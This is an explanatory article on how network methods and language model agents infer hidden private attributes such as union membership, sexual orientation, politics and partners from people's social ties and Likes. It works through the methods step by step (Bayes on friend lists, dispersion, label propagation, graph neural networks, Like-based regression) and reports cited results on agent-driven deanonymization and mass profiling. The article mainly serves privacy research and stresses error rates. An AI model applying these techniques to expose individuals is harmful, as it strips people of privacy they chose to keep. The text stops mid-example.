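# How language model agents infer private attributes from people's connections

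## What are relational data, and what is attribute inference?

Attribute inference means estimating a fact about a person that does not appear in the available data. The fact may be ordinary, such as a home town, or something the person has reason to keep private, such as a diagnosis, a sexual orientation or a vote. Much of the evidence for these estimates comes from relational data, which are records of a person's connections, such as friends, follows, phone calls, group memberships, relatives and places shared with others. For a long time, only analysts with special datasets or investigators with enough time could make much use of these records. Language model agents, which are programs that search, read and run code until they finish a task, now do a growing part of that work.

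The idea that connections hold information about individuals is older than computers. In autumn 1932, 14 girls ran away from the Hudson School for Girls in upstate New York within two weeks, about 30 times the normal rate. The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno and his collaborator Helen Jennings had mapped the girls' feelings toward one another, and Moreno argued that a girl's position on this map, more than her personality, determined whether and when she ran. *Network Analysis in the Social Sciences* (Borgatti, Mehra and colleagues, 2009) begins its history of the field with this episode.

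### People and ties

The field still uses the simple form of Moreno's maps. In *What is Social Network Analysis?*, Scott (2012) treats individuals or groups as points and the relations between them as lines. A tie is a line that connects two people, or a person and a group, page or place.

In a hypothetical warehouse, some of the staff belong to a trade union. Malik and Ines state their membership on public profiles. Rosa has never mentioned the union, but she follows Malik on a photo-sharing site and phones Ines most weeks. Dieter works the same shift but has no ties to either of them, and he hasn't said whether he is a member. Someone who has only these records could still infer that Rosa is more likely than Dieter to be a member, because connected people tend to be more alike than strangers. Sociologists call this tendency homophily.

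In *De-anonymizing Social Networks* (2009), Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov model a social network as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is the set of people and E is the set of ties between them. Each person has a set of attributes X, such as a name or telephone number, and each tie has a set of attributes Y, such as the type of relationship. "Directed" means that a tie can run one way, as when Rosa follows Malik but he doesn't follow her back. Attribute inference then means using E and Y to fill in a missing value in X. Narayanan and Shmatikov add that some attributes, such as a person's number of ties, can be read from the graph's structure alone. That number can be sensitive even after every name and label has been removed.

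Relational data differ from ordinary survey data, in which each respondent answers for one person. Network analysis focuses on the relations among people, so researchers usually do not sample those people independently, as the textbook *Introduction to social network methods* points out. In the warehouse example, this affects Ines's privacy because Rosa's call log is also a record about Ines, whether or not Ines agreed to share anything.

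Friend and follow lists are the most familiar relational data. Call and contact records add timing and frequency, which help tell a sister from a plumber. Groups and likes connect a person to a thing, but an analyst can easily turn them into ties between people. Scott did this by hand in the 1970s while studying who controlled Scottish companies. One set of cards listed each company's directors, another listed each director's companies, and two people on the same board counted as connected. Shared places work similarly, since two phones that spend every night at one address probably belong to one household.

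In family records, a few relationships imply many others. Borgatti and colleagues describe how anthropologists represented kinship with a few basic relations, such as "parent of" and "married to", and combined them to derive others, such as "cousin" and "in-law". If their parents' births are on file, two people can be identified as cousins without a separate entry for that relationship.

Some ties are better evidence than others. Borgatti and colleagues sort ties into similarities (such as being neighbours), social relations (being cousins), interactions (calling each other) and flows (a payment from one person to another). A call every evening is better evidence than using the same gym, which may reflect only where two people live.

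Ties between people also appear in ordinary prose, whenever someone mentions a sister or a former boss by name. For an experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from online profiles but kept the names of connected people, which they considered too broad to identify a profile's owner on their own. A language model can read such mentions directly from the text, whereas software for analysing networks traditionally needed them in a table first.

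### Attributes, hidden ties and identities

Someone who holds relational data can try to learn several things from them. Attribute inference means estimating a fact about a person, such as whether Rosa belongs to the union. Inferring a hidden tie means working out an unrecorded connection between people, such as concluding that Rosa and Dieter are brother and sister because both phone the same number in the same village every Sunday. Re-identification means establishing who an unnamed record or account belongs to, such as finding out that Rosa writes an anonymous account that complains about the warehouse. The survey *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) calls these attribute disclosure, link disclosure and identity disclosure.

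Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, formally define two of these tasks, identity attacks and attribute attacks, which use the same inputs and differ only in their output. The inputs are a snapshot of a platform and a list of target users whose friends and behaviour are available. The snapshot contains the social graph, the users' behaviour and some information about their attributes. The goal of an identity attack is to map each target to a known identity, and the goal of an attribute attack is to infer each target's attributes.

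An attacker can still succeed at one task without succeeding at the other. Suppose the warehouse publishes an anonymous staff survey in which every record matches at least four others in age and job, a precaution called k-anonymity (here with k = 5). If all five people who share Rosa's age and job ticked "union member", anyone who knows her age and job learns her answer without finding out which record is hers. Beigi and Liu describe this as a homogeneity attack. The guide *Privacy in Sensor-Driven Human Data Collection* (2014) makes the same distinction for networks. It calls protection against re-identification "only part of the solution" because a person's position in the network can reveal an attribute. It cites a study in which researchers used public friendships and group memberships to recover gender, religion and origin that users had hidden. In practice, success at one task can help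 with the other. Beigi and Liu note that attribute disclosure becomes more probable once identities are accurately known. Similarly, an attacker who discovers a person's brother can also use all of the brother's ties.

Findings also differ in where they come from. Malik's union membership is a stated fact. If a local archive had posted a scan of an old union newsletter that listed Rosa as a delegate, that would be a fact found elsewhere, and it might be out of date or about another woman of the same name. An estimate based on Rosa's ties to Malik and Ines is an inferred probability. It can be wrong even if every record behind it is correct, and there is no document that Rosa could ask someone to correct.

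The line between finding a fact and inferring it is not always sharp. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote dossiers on consenting volunteers, and one agent worked out a home address from the name of a family's e-mail domain. The volunteer commented, "I don't think this is recorded anywhere on the internet." A deduction like this, or that two people are cousins, can be close to certain, but a guess about someone's politics from a list of friends is far from it. Yet both can appear in the same profile, written with equal confidence. The profiles that Lermen and colleagues gave their agents contained both stated and inferred facts, and unless each fact stays labelled as stated or inferred, an early guess can later become a premise.

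### Counting right and wrong guesses

How far to trust an inferred probability depends on a few quantities, which one table of invented data can show. Suppose 100 of the warehouse staff, including Rosa and Dieter, don't say whether they belong to the union, and a researcher later learns whether each of them does. The researcher sorts them by how many openly declared members they have ties to.

| Ties to declared members | Belong to the union | Do not belong | All |
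|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| None | 1 | 60 | 61 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of a population that has an attribute, and it is the best estimate for a person when nothing else is known about them. Here it is 10 in 100. Rosa has two ties, and 3 of the 9 people in her row are members, so her ties raise the estimate from 10% to 33%. She is still more likely not to be a member. Dieter has no such ties, so his estimate falls below 2%.

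Someone has to choose a threshold before the estimates can be used to accuse people or compile a mailing list. Suppose the employer flags everyone with two or more ties, which gives 14 people, of whom 7 are members. Precision is the share of positive guesses that are right, here 7 of 14, or 50%. Recall is the share of true cases that are found, here 7 of 10, or 70%. Raising the threshold to three ties increases precision to 80% but cuts recall to 40%, so either figure alone is an incomplete account of the result.

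Accuracy alone is less useful than it sounds. With the threshold at two ties, the employer classifies 90 of the 100 people correctly, including the 83 non-members who are not flagged. An employer who flagged nobody would also classify 90 people correctly.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that a method ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The member has more ties than the non-member in 725 of them, and the same number in 128, which each count as half a success. The AUC is therefore (725 + 64) / 900, or about 0.88. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

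A method with an AUC of 0.88 can still have very poor precision. If the same method is applied to a firm of 1,000 silent staff where only 10 belong to the union, and ties are as informative as before, the two-tie cutoff still identifies 7 of the 10 members. But it also wrongly flags about 77 of the 990 non-members, so precision drops to roughly 8%, while recall and AUC stay the same. The base rate matters so much because many of the attributes people most want to keep private are rare.

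The difficulty of re-identification also depends on how many candidates there are and whether the right person is among them. Lermen and colleagues point out that a random guess between two candidates, one of them correct, succeeds half the time, while picking the right person from 10,000 takes a far stronger method. If the person is probably not among the candidates, any name the method returns is likely to be wrong. Their method can therefore return no name, and a fair test has to count those cases as well as the names it returns.

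### Agents and the cost of looking

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text. In a chatbot, it answers a message and waits for the next one. A language model agent is a language model that plans steps, uses tools such as search and code, and uses the result of each step to choose the next until a task is done. RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* lists searching the web, sending e-mails and booking tickets among the everyday tasks agents do for their users. *AgentPProf* (2026) reports that complex agents now run for hours or days. In experiments by Lermen and colleagues, an agent received a description of an unnamed person, searched the web, compared sources, and then either proposed an identity or gave up.

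A competent human could carry out all of those steps, but the labour they used to require protected people. Practical obscurity is the protection that public facts have when finding and joining them takes too much effort. The term entered American freedom-of-information law through a 1989 Supreme Court decision, as Schulz explains in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. A CBS correspondent and a press organisation had asked the FBI for the "rap sheet" (the compiled history of arrests, charges and convictions) of a man with alleged links to organised crime. The correspondent could have obtained arrest information at local courthouses, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The Court nevertheless ruled unanimously that the FBI could withhold the compilation, which meant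 that a collection of public entries could be private. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the result "strikingly broad".

The ruling limited what the government had to hand over, but it did not stop anyone from driving round the courthouses and searching through paper files. The effort involved deterred all but "the determined and resourceful", a phrase recorded by the Society of American Archivists.

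Scott's account of the company directors suggests how much work the joining alone could take. After copying out the names, Scott had to establish whether a "J. Smith" on one board and a "Brigadier General H. J. Smith" on another were the same man, by looking for similar names and checking them against other sources. The basic features of the network emerged about three years after the work began. By 2012 a laptop could do in under a second the calculations that had needed a night on a supercomputer in 1984, but Scott warned that the data still required a great deal of cleaning by hand. Reading and matching records became nearly effortless only much later.

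That remaining expense protected most people, because an investigator had to pay it again for each new target. If one inquiry takes a week, a list of 10,000 names takes about two centuries of work, which nobody would spend on people of no particular interest. Anyone who did attract interest always had less protection. Paleka and colleagues mention that data brokers, face-search services and skilled investigators could already get past it before agents existed. Their own agents matched professional investigators at an eighteenth of the cost. Lermen and colleagues likewise attribute the change more to lower cost than to greater skill, since a good investigator with a reason to look would also have recognised the clues their models use.

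## Why do connections reveal what a person has not said?

Easy searching matters largely because people's ties reveal a lot about them. They do so through several mechanisms that can operate separately. For example, someone with a mixed group of friends may still belong to a club that reveals something about its members, or have friends who mostly befriend one kind of person.

### Friends who are alike

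Altenburger and Ugander (2017), in *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, trace homophily to two sources. In choice homophily, people prefer friends who resemble them. In induced homophily, people befriend those around them in a school, workplace or neighbourhood that has already brought similar people together. Shared settings make it harder to know how much each friend adds to an estimate of a person's private attributes.

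Suppose 5% of the adults in a town belong to a certain church. Nora has never mentioned religion, but anyone can look up her ten friends. On average, 20% of a member's friends are openly members, compared with 4% of a non-member's friends. Three of Nora's ten friends are openly members.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with new evidence. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if Nora is a member divided by its probability if she isn't. A friend who is openly a member is 0.20/0.04 = 5 times as probable if Nora is a member. Each of the other seven friends is 0.80/0.96, or about 0.83, times as probable, so each counts slightly against membership. If the ten friends are independent pieces of evidence, the likelihood ratio is

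5³ × (0.80/0.96)⁷ ≈ 34.9

A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 34.9 gives odds of about 1.84 to 1, or a probability of about 65%. The same calculation for other numbers of friends shows how steeply the estimate climbs.

| Openly members among ten friends | Probability that Nora is a member |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 92% |

If only one of Nora's ten friends is openly a member, the estimated probability that she is a member stays almost exactly at the base rate, because the other nine friends offset the evidence from that one. If none of them is openly a member, the probability falls well below the base rate.

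Suppose the three church members all work with Nora at the bakery. Meeting one of them meant meeting all three, so the three friendships are closer to one piece of evidence. Counting them once gives a likelihood ratio of 5 × (0.80/0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.4 and a probability of about 7%. The estimate from the same ten names is therefore 65% or 7%, depending on how Nora met three of them, and a list of friends doesn't usually include how they met. People's friends often know one another, so an analyst who treats every tie as independent will tend to be overconfident.

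### Friends of friends

Some attributes, such as gender, show little homophily. In many friendship networks, women's friends are only slightly more likely to be women than men's friends are, so the genders of a person's friends reveal almost nothing about that person's own. Altenburger and Ugander found that the network could still reveal a person's gender, because some people strongly prefer friends of one gender, regardless of their own. They named this pattern monophily, "love of one".

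As an exaggerated example, suppose half the students at a college are women. Among both men and women, half the students have a circle of friends that is 80% women, and the other half have one that is 20% women. On average, both men's and women's friends are half women, so knowing the gender of a student's friend doesn't help an analyst guess the student's own. But two friends of the same student have the same gender with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The analyst should therefore guess a student's gender from the genders of their friends' other friends, rather than from those of the friends themselves.

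Altenburger and Ugander measured homophily and monophily separately. Their homophily index h is the share of a group's ties that stay inside the group. Without homophily, h equals the group's share of the population. For monophily, they let each person's preference for their own group vary around h with variance φh(1 − h). If φ is zero, everyone in the group has the same underlying preference and only chance makes their circles differ. As φ increases, more people have lopsided circles.

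They applied this to Facebook friendships at 97 American colleges, using data collected in September 2005. At Amherst College, with 1,015 women and 1,017 men in the data, h was 0.55 for women and 0.51 for men, so homophily was slight. The value of φ was 0.04 for both, which means women's individual preferences had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, much less than in the imaginary college. With a spread of 10 points around an even split, the 68% in the example would drop to 52%. One friend of a friend is therefore very weak evidence, and a useful guess requires combining evidence from a great many.

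When Altenburger and Ugander hid some students' genders and tried to recover them, methods based on friends of friends clearly beat methods based on friends, both at Amherst and across the colleges. In all 97 networks, students' preferences for the gender of their friends varied more than chance would explain. Polling friends worked better at colleges with more homophily, while polling friends of friends worked better at colleges with more monophily. Friendship networks from American high schools gave similar results.

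Altenburger and Ugander went beyond these correlations between colleges by simulating networks in which they could switch each property on or off. When a network had monophily but no homophily, methods based on friends couldn't predict the attribute, but methods based on friends of friends still predicted it well. Homophily is therefore enough to make an attribute predictable, but it isn't necessary.

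Search engines can use a similar pattern. Car manufacturers rarely link to one another's websites, but the same third parties link to many of them, so a search engine can infer that they are related. Likewise, people can't reliably tell what their friend list reveals by looking through it, because the informative part is in other people's lists.

The researchers removed students who hadn't stated a gender, then hid labels at random among the rest. In real life, missing labels may not be random, because people who choose to conceal something may differ from people who don't, in their friendships as well as in the attribute.

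### Groups and pages

Groups often form around the attributes an analyst wants to infer. In *To Join or Not to Join*, Zheleva and Getoor (2009) tested how much group memberships add to friendships as evidence of private attributes on several sites. On Flickr, a photo-sharing site, they guessed which of 55 countries each of 9,179 users lived in. On Facebook, they guessed the gender and political views of first-year students at a small college, treating favourite books, music and films as groups. On Dogster, a social network for dogs, they guessed the type of breed. They treated half of the profiles as private and learned from the other half.

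The table gives the percentage of private profiles for which each method guessed correctly. The first column shows the percentage from always guessing the most common answer.

| Attribute | Most common answer | Vote among friends | Each friend as a separate clue | Groups | Groups, about half of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country (Flickr) | 27.7 | 28.4 | 56.5 | 63.5 | 83.6 |
| Gender (Facebook) | 50.0 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 77.2 |
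| Political views (Facebook) | 56.5 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| Type of breed (Dogster) | 28.6 | – | – | 65.5 | 82.0 |

A vote among a user's friends was almost useless for predicting country and gender. Only 23.5% of the ties on Flickr joined two users from the same country. Zheleva and Getoor got more information from the same friendships with a method they called LINK, which records, for every person in the network, whether the user is that person's friend. From the public profiles, the software learns which people tend to have friends from Brazil, whether or not they are Brazilian themselves. Altenburger and Ugander later showed that this makes LINK a friends-of-friends method, and they attribute its success with gender to monophily.

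Predictions based on groups were more accurate still, except for political views, where they were less accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Zheleva and Getoor suggest that first-year students' favourites may have little to do with their politics, and that lists of books and films aren't real social groups.

Not every group helps, so Zheleva and Getoor looked for the useful ones by calculating each group's entropy, which measures how mixed its members are. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of known members with each answer. A group scores 0 if all its members come from one country, 0.47 if nine in ten do and the rest come from another, and 1 if they are split evenly between two. Keeping only groups that scored below 0.5 and had enough public profiles to make the score reliable raised accuracy on Flickr to 83.6%, but the method could then guess for only 51% of the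 private profiles. Small and medium-sized groups were also more informative than large ones.

A group's name can be a poor guide to how much membership reveals about a person. The group on Flickr with the most mixed nationalities was, unsurprisingly, a travel atlas, but one of the most uniform was "::PONX::", the title of a Mexican magazine. Membership in that group helped the researchers conclude that a user who claimed to come from all over the world was most likely from Mexico. Someone who joins such a group may not realize that it reveals their nationality.

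Turning groups into ties between people, as Scott did with company boards, loses information. On Flickr, it increased the average number of ties per user from 142 to 7,239, out of a possible 9,178. With most users tied to most others, a tie revealed very little about either person. Accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 63.5% from using the groups directly.

### Position in the network

All of these methods need somebody to have stated the attribute, but sometimes the pattern of ties is informative without any labels. Backstrom and Kleinberg (2013), in *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties*, tried to identify a person's romantic partner from an unlabelled map of that person's friends and the ties among them.

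The friend who shares the most mutual friends with a person tends to be a colleague or classmate, not their partner. Suppose Rosa, from the warehouse, shares six friends with Ines, all warehouse staff who know one another, but only four with her husband Paul: her sister, a colleague, an old schoolmate and a neighbour. Counting mutual friends would pick Ines. But Rosa has introduced Paul to people from different parts of her life, who have no reason to know one another except through the couple.

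Backstrom and Kleinberg's measure, dispersion, captures this. Take the mutual friends of two people u and v, and count the pairs (s, t) among them who are not friends and who have no friend in common within u's circle, apart from u and v themselves:

disp(u, v) = Σ d(s, t), where d(s, t) is 1 for such a pair and 0 otherwise.

Ines scores 0 because all six of her mutual friends with Rosa know one another. If no two of Paul's four mutual friends with Rosa are connected in either way, he scores 6, since four people form six pairs. Dividing by the number of mutual friends improves the measure and gives Paul 6/4 = 1.5. Another version repeats the calculation and gives more weight to mutual friends who have high dispersion with u.

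The main test used about 1.3 million Facebook users aged 20 or over, each with between 50 and 2,000 friends and a declared partner. The researchers hid the partner's identity and checked whether each measure ranked the partner first among the user's friends. Counting mutual friends succeeded for 24.7% of users. Dispersion divided by mutual friends succeeded for 48.0%, and the repeated version for 50.6%, or 60.7% among married users. Random guessing would succeed at most 2% of the time, since everyone had at least 50 friends. Dispersion also did better than two direct signs of attention, which were how many photos the pair appeared in together (41.5%) and how often the user had viewed the friend's profile (30.1%). A model that combined 120 measures of structure and interaction reached 70.5%.

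When the measure did not rank a married user's spouse first, it often ranked a relative first, because relatives also know people from every part of someone's life. The top-ranked friend was either the spouse or a relative about three times in four. Among users who listed themselves as in a relationship that was up to a year old, those whose partner did not rank first were roughly 50% more likely to be single 60 days later.

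In these results, Backstrom and Kleinberg already knew that each person had a partner on Facebook and had to identify which friend it was. Network structure alone did this well, but it was poor at showing whether a person had a partner at all. In a sample of about 129,000 people, predictions from network structure were right 61.6% of the time, compared with 59.8% for assuming that everyone had a partner and 67.9% for predictions from age, gender, country and time on the site together. Single people also have siblings and old friends who know people from several of their social circles, so having such a tie doesn't show that someone has a partner.

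### Combining the signals

The methods described so far use only a person's friends, or at most friends of friends. Most people in a large network state very little, so a person may have few friends whose attribute is known. Label propagation addresses this by using guesses about some people to make guesses about others. Altenburger and Ugander describe a well-known version, published by Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty in 2003, as an iterated form of the vote among friends.

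A small network of five invented people shows how this works. Ada is openly a member of an organisation, Eve has said that she isn't, and Ben, Cleo and Dan haven't said either way. Ada, Ben and Cleo are all friends with one another. Dan is friends with Cleo and Eve.

1. Give Ada a score of 1 and Eve a score of 0, and keep both fixed.
2. Give the three silent people a starting score of 0.5.
3. Replace each silent person's score with the average of their friends' scores from the previous round.
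4. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

| Round | Ben | Cleo | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Final | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

In round 1, for example, Cleo's score is the average of Ada's 1, Ben's 0.5 and Dan's 0.5. Dan's only friend with a known answer is Eve, so a simple vote would give him a score of 0. Propagation gives him a final score of 0.375, because he is friends with Cleo, who is friends with Ada. That score is the chance that someone who starts at Dan and keeps moving to a randomly chosen friend reaches Ada before Eve.

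The calculation leaves out the base rate, so Dan would get the same score whether members made up half the population or one person in a thousand. The score is therefore not a 37.5% probability that he is a member. Label propagation also depends on homophily. In Altenburger and Ugander's simulation with monophily alone, it had no predictive power, even when the vote was repeated.

Gong and Liu (2016), in *You are Who You Know and How You Behave*, combined friendships, behaviour and stated attributes in one network. The network has a point for each person, each app, book or film that people can review, and each attribute value, such as a city or an employer. Lines connect each person to their friends, the items they have reviewed and the attributes they have stated.

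To infer an attribute such as a city, the method first gives the target a fixed number of votes. In every round, it divides each person's votes among their friends, people who reviewed the same items and people who share a stated attribute with them. In the experiments, each of these three groups got an equal share, and a tenth of everyone's votes went back to the target in each round. After about 20 rounds, the people most closely connected to the target hold the most votes. The method then splits each of those people's votes among their own stated cities and guesses the city with the highest total.

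Returning a tenth of the votes to the target in each round keeps them concentrated near that person. Gong and Liu prove that without this step, the votes in a connected network settle into the same distribution wherever they start, so the method would give every target the same answer.

Gong and Liu tested this on 1.1 million users of Google+, Google's now-closed social network, and their public reviews in Google's app store. For 57% of the test users, the method's first guess at a city was one where the user had lived. Accuracy rose to over 90% when the researchers guessed only for the half of users with the highest confidence scores, which were based on how far the leading cities stood apart from the rest. Averaged over cities, employers and university subjects, precision was about 20% higher in relative terms than with the best method that used only friends, and about twice as high as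 with reviews alone.

Friendships thus contributed most to the predictions, and adding reviews improved them. Feeding friendships and reviews side by side into an ordinary statistical classifier gave much lower precision than passing votes through the joint network. This may help explain why Zheleva and Getoor, who used the side-by-side method, found no significant gain from adding friendships to groups.

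The 57% applies to fairly easy targets. Only about 8% of the Google+ users had stated one of the 70 cities in the study. Gong and Liu drew their roughly 1,050 test users from people who had stated an attribute and had reviewed at least five items. Accuracy rose with the number of reviews, so users with fewer reviews would be harder to place. Gong and Liu mention sexual orientation and political views as other attributes that might be inferred, but they didn't test them.

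In all of these methods, a researcher decides how information moves through the network, but a graph neural network learns this from examples. Each person starts with a list of numbers describing their known features. Each layer of the neural network combines the lists of a person's neighbours and uses the result to update that person's own list. After two layers, the list contains information from friends of friends. Label propagation passes along a single score per person and always averages the scores, whereas a graph neural network passes along the whole list and adjusts how it combines lists until its predictions fit people whose attributes are known.

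This makes it possible, in principle, to learn the patterns in one network and apply them in another where nobody has stated the attribute. *Taipan* (Song and Palanisamy, February 2026) tested this. It learns several attributes together from a network in which they are known. It then predicts them in the target network, keeps the most confident predictions, and retrains on those to adapt to the new setting.

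Two of the four datasets come from Pokec, a Slovak social network, each covering one province. The attributes were region, gender and age. Song and Palanisamy trained Taipan on half of one province's data and tested it on the other half. It got all three attributes right for 57% of users, compared with 22% for random guesses weighted by how common each answer was. Separate models for each attribute had a higher average AUC than Taipan (0.82 compared with 0.77), but got all three right for only 49% of users. Learning the attributes together seems to help mainly in getting all three right for the same person.

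In the other province, Taipan's AUC fell to 0.66, and it got all three attributes right for 35% of users. The simpler separate models did better on both counts, with 0.73 and 37%. In a third test, Taipan learned from credit card customers and made guesses about clients of a German bank. Its AUC there was between 0.51 and 0.54, barely better than guessing, although Song and Palanisamy describe the method as still effective. So far, the evidence for transfer is limited to closely related networks, and it doesn't favour the more elaborate method.

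These figures also don't reflect friendships alone. In the two financial datasets, a tie links customers with similar accounts or payments, who may never have met. The Pokec users are connected by real friendships, but their records also contain more than 250 other attributes that the model could use. Every trained model in the comparison is a graph neural network with access to both the ties and the attributes, so the results can't show how much the ties add.

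In all four datasets, Taipan was more often right about people whose neighbours shared their attributes. It was also more often right about people with many ties, most clearly among the bank clients and in one of the two Slovak provinces. Song and Palanisamy studied only networks with homophily, so whether a method like theirs could also exploit monophily is untested.

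## How well do connections reveal sexuality, politics and health?

Researchers have tested guesses about sexuality, politics and health much less often than guesses about less sensitive attributes, such as the region where someone lives. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?* (Hinds and Joinson, 2018) covers 327 studies that inferred personal attributes from online traces. Of these, 241 looked at gender and 157 at age, but only 33 looked at political orientation, 9 at health and 7 at sexual orientation. Many of the studies relied on what people write instead of their ties, and only one of the nine on health used network data. The evidence on inferring sexuality, politics and health from connections therefore comes from a small number of experiments, which differ in the people they covered, the ties they used, and how the researchers knew the right answers.

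### Sexual orientation and friends

As students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree began a class project in 2007 on what Facebook friendships reveal. Their paper, *Gaydar: Facebook friendships expose sexual orientation*, appeared in First Monday's *Volume 14, Number 10* (2009). They analysed 4,080 profiles from the MIT network. According to ABC News' *'Gaydar' on Facebook* (2009), these included 1,544 men who said they were straight, 33 who said they were gay and 21 who said they were bisexual. The study treated these self-descriptions as correct.

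For each man, the students worked out x, the percentage of his friends who said they were gay men. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that turns a number like this into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

The method fits a and b to data on the men whose orientation is known. If b is positive, a higher percentage of gay friends raises the estimated probability that a man is gay. Marcus (2009) reports in *‘Too much information’* that the percentage of gay friends was between 3 and 18.3 times as high for gay men as for straight men.

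On the test data, the program misclassified 17% of gay men as straight and 22% of straight men as gay, according to the statistics blog FlowingData. Few of the men were gay, so at those rates most of the men it flagged as gay would be straight. Running it on all the men who had declared themselves gay or straight would flag about 27 gay men and 340 straight ones. It would classify 78% of the men correctly, while labeling everyone straight would be correct for 98%. The friend lists did contain information about sexuality, since a gay man was almost four times as likely as a straight man to be flagged.

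Jernigan and Mistree also ran the program on 947 men who hadn't stated their orientation. They personally knew that ten of these men were gay, and the program labelled all ten correctly. This check couldn't detect false alarms, which were the larger problem in the test data, because a program that labelled every man gay would also have got all ten right.

The ten men had presumably told at least a few people at MIT, or the students wouldn't have known. Someone who has told nobody may have fewer openly gay friends for the program to count. Judith Donath of the MIT Media Lab similarly told ABC News that success with some gay men didn't mean the program could identify the most discreet ones.

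The program did worse with lesbians and with bisexual men and women. It had only 21 bisexual men to learn from, too few to expect good results for that group. Hal Abelson, who taught the class, said that classroom limitations had kept the students from meeting rigorous scientific standards.

Hinds and Joinson give an AUC of about 0.80 for this study and for two studies of the now-defunct network Friendster. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) reports that about 30% of ties on Friendster joined users of the same sexual-orientation class, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing what percentage to expect by chance.

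### Sexual orientation and liked pages

A much larger study used people's ties to pages rather than to friends. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) analysed the Facebook Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States. A Like is a click that records approval of something on Facebook, such as a band, a brand, a film or a friend's photo. The volunteers used an app called myPersonality, which Stillwell owned, and shared their profiles, Likes and psychological test results.

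The researchers checked predictions of sexual orientation against the "Interested in" field on Facebook profiles. They labelled users interested only in their own sex as homosexual, a group that made up 4.3% of the men and 2.4% of the women. They had no category for bisexual users.

The method had four steps:

1. The researchers built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 things that users had liked. A cell contained 1 if the user had liked that thing and 0 if not. About ten million cells contained a 1, which is roughly 0.3% of the table.
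2. They compressed the columns with singular-value decomposition, a technique that replaces many overlapping columns with a few "components". Each component is a weighted mixture of Likes that tend to occur together, so one might give high scores to fans of several similar singers. Most predictions used 100 components, but sexual orientation used 30 because fewer users had given the information.
3. They fitted a logistic regression like the one in the MIT study, with a user's component scores in place of the percentage of gay friends.
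4. They split the users into ten parts, fitted the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. The model therefore never made a prediction about someone it had learned from.

The AUC was 0.88 for men and 0.75 for women. Kosinski and colleagues write that the model correctly discriminated between gay and straight men "in 88% of cases". This figure is the AUC, so each case is a pair of men, one gay and one straight, and the 88% is not the share of men the model classified correctly.

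Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked anything explicitly gay, such as "Being Gay" or the No H8 Campaign for same-sex marriage. The model relied mostly on popular Likes that were each only weakly informative, such as the singer Britney Spears and the television series *Desperate Housewives*, both moderately indicative of being gay.

Weak clues can add up quickly. Suppose a man has liked five pages, each twice as popular among gay men as among straight men. If the five Likes were independent, they would multiply the odds that he is gay by 2⁵ = 32, raising the estimated probability from the base rate of 4.3% to about 59%. Real Likes overlap, as Nora's friends from the bakery did. For example, someone who likes one pop singer often likes another. Combining the overlapping columns into components and weighting the components together helps keep the model from counting the same taste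 several times.

This makes the inference hard to avoid. Even someone who decides not to like a page called "Being Gay" can't tell which of their favourite singers and programmes will count as evidence. Kosinski and colleagues also warn that avoiding explicitly gay content may not be enough to keep one's orientation private.

Accuracy also depends on the number of Likes. The median user had 68, and some had only one. The researchers took 500 users with at least 300 Likes each and tested the model on random selections of different sizes. Even one Like gave better predictions than guessing, and additional Likes helped less and less. But they report this only for gender, age and one personality trait, so it's unclear how many Likes it takes to reach the reported accuracy for sexual orientation.

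### Politics

The same data gave an AUC of 0.85 for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans. The political labels came from the profiles of 9,752 users. Kosinski and colleagues describe these labels as "Liberal" or "Conservative" in one place and by party in another. Some of the evidence was direct, such as a Like for Barack Obama's page. But they found that this page was also relatively popular among Christians, African Americans and gay users, so a single Like can affect estimates of several attributes.

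This result seems to conflict with that of Zheleva and Getoor, whose predictions of students' politics from favourite books, music and films were worse than always guessing the most common answer. One likely reason is that the students came from a single year at a small college, where few people would share any given favourite, while Kosinski and colleagues could learn from thousands of labelled users. Another is that Facebook users could like politicians as well as films. A team at the University of Texas at Dallas, which collected more than 167,000 profiles in 2007, also found large differences between clues, and told ABC News that certain group memberships and favourite films predicted political affiliation better than others.

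Most studies of political orientation put people into two to four groups, but the political scientist Pablo Barberá estimated each person's position on a continuous left-right scale. According to Hinds and Joinson, his method uses only the accounts that a person follows on Twitter. Barberá applied it in the United States and several European countries, and the estimates correlated strongly with voting records. Voting records are a better check than most because they come from outside the platform.

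An invented example shows how follows can place someone on such a scale. Suppose five politicians sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, running from left to right, and people are more likely to follow politicians close to their own position. If d is the distance between a user and a politician, let the probability of following be

P(follow) = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 − d²))

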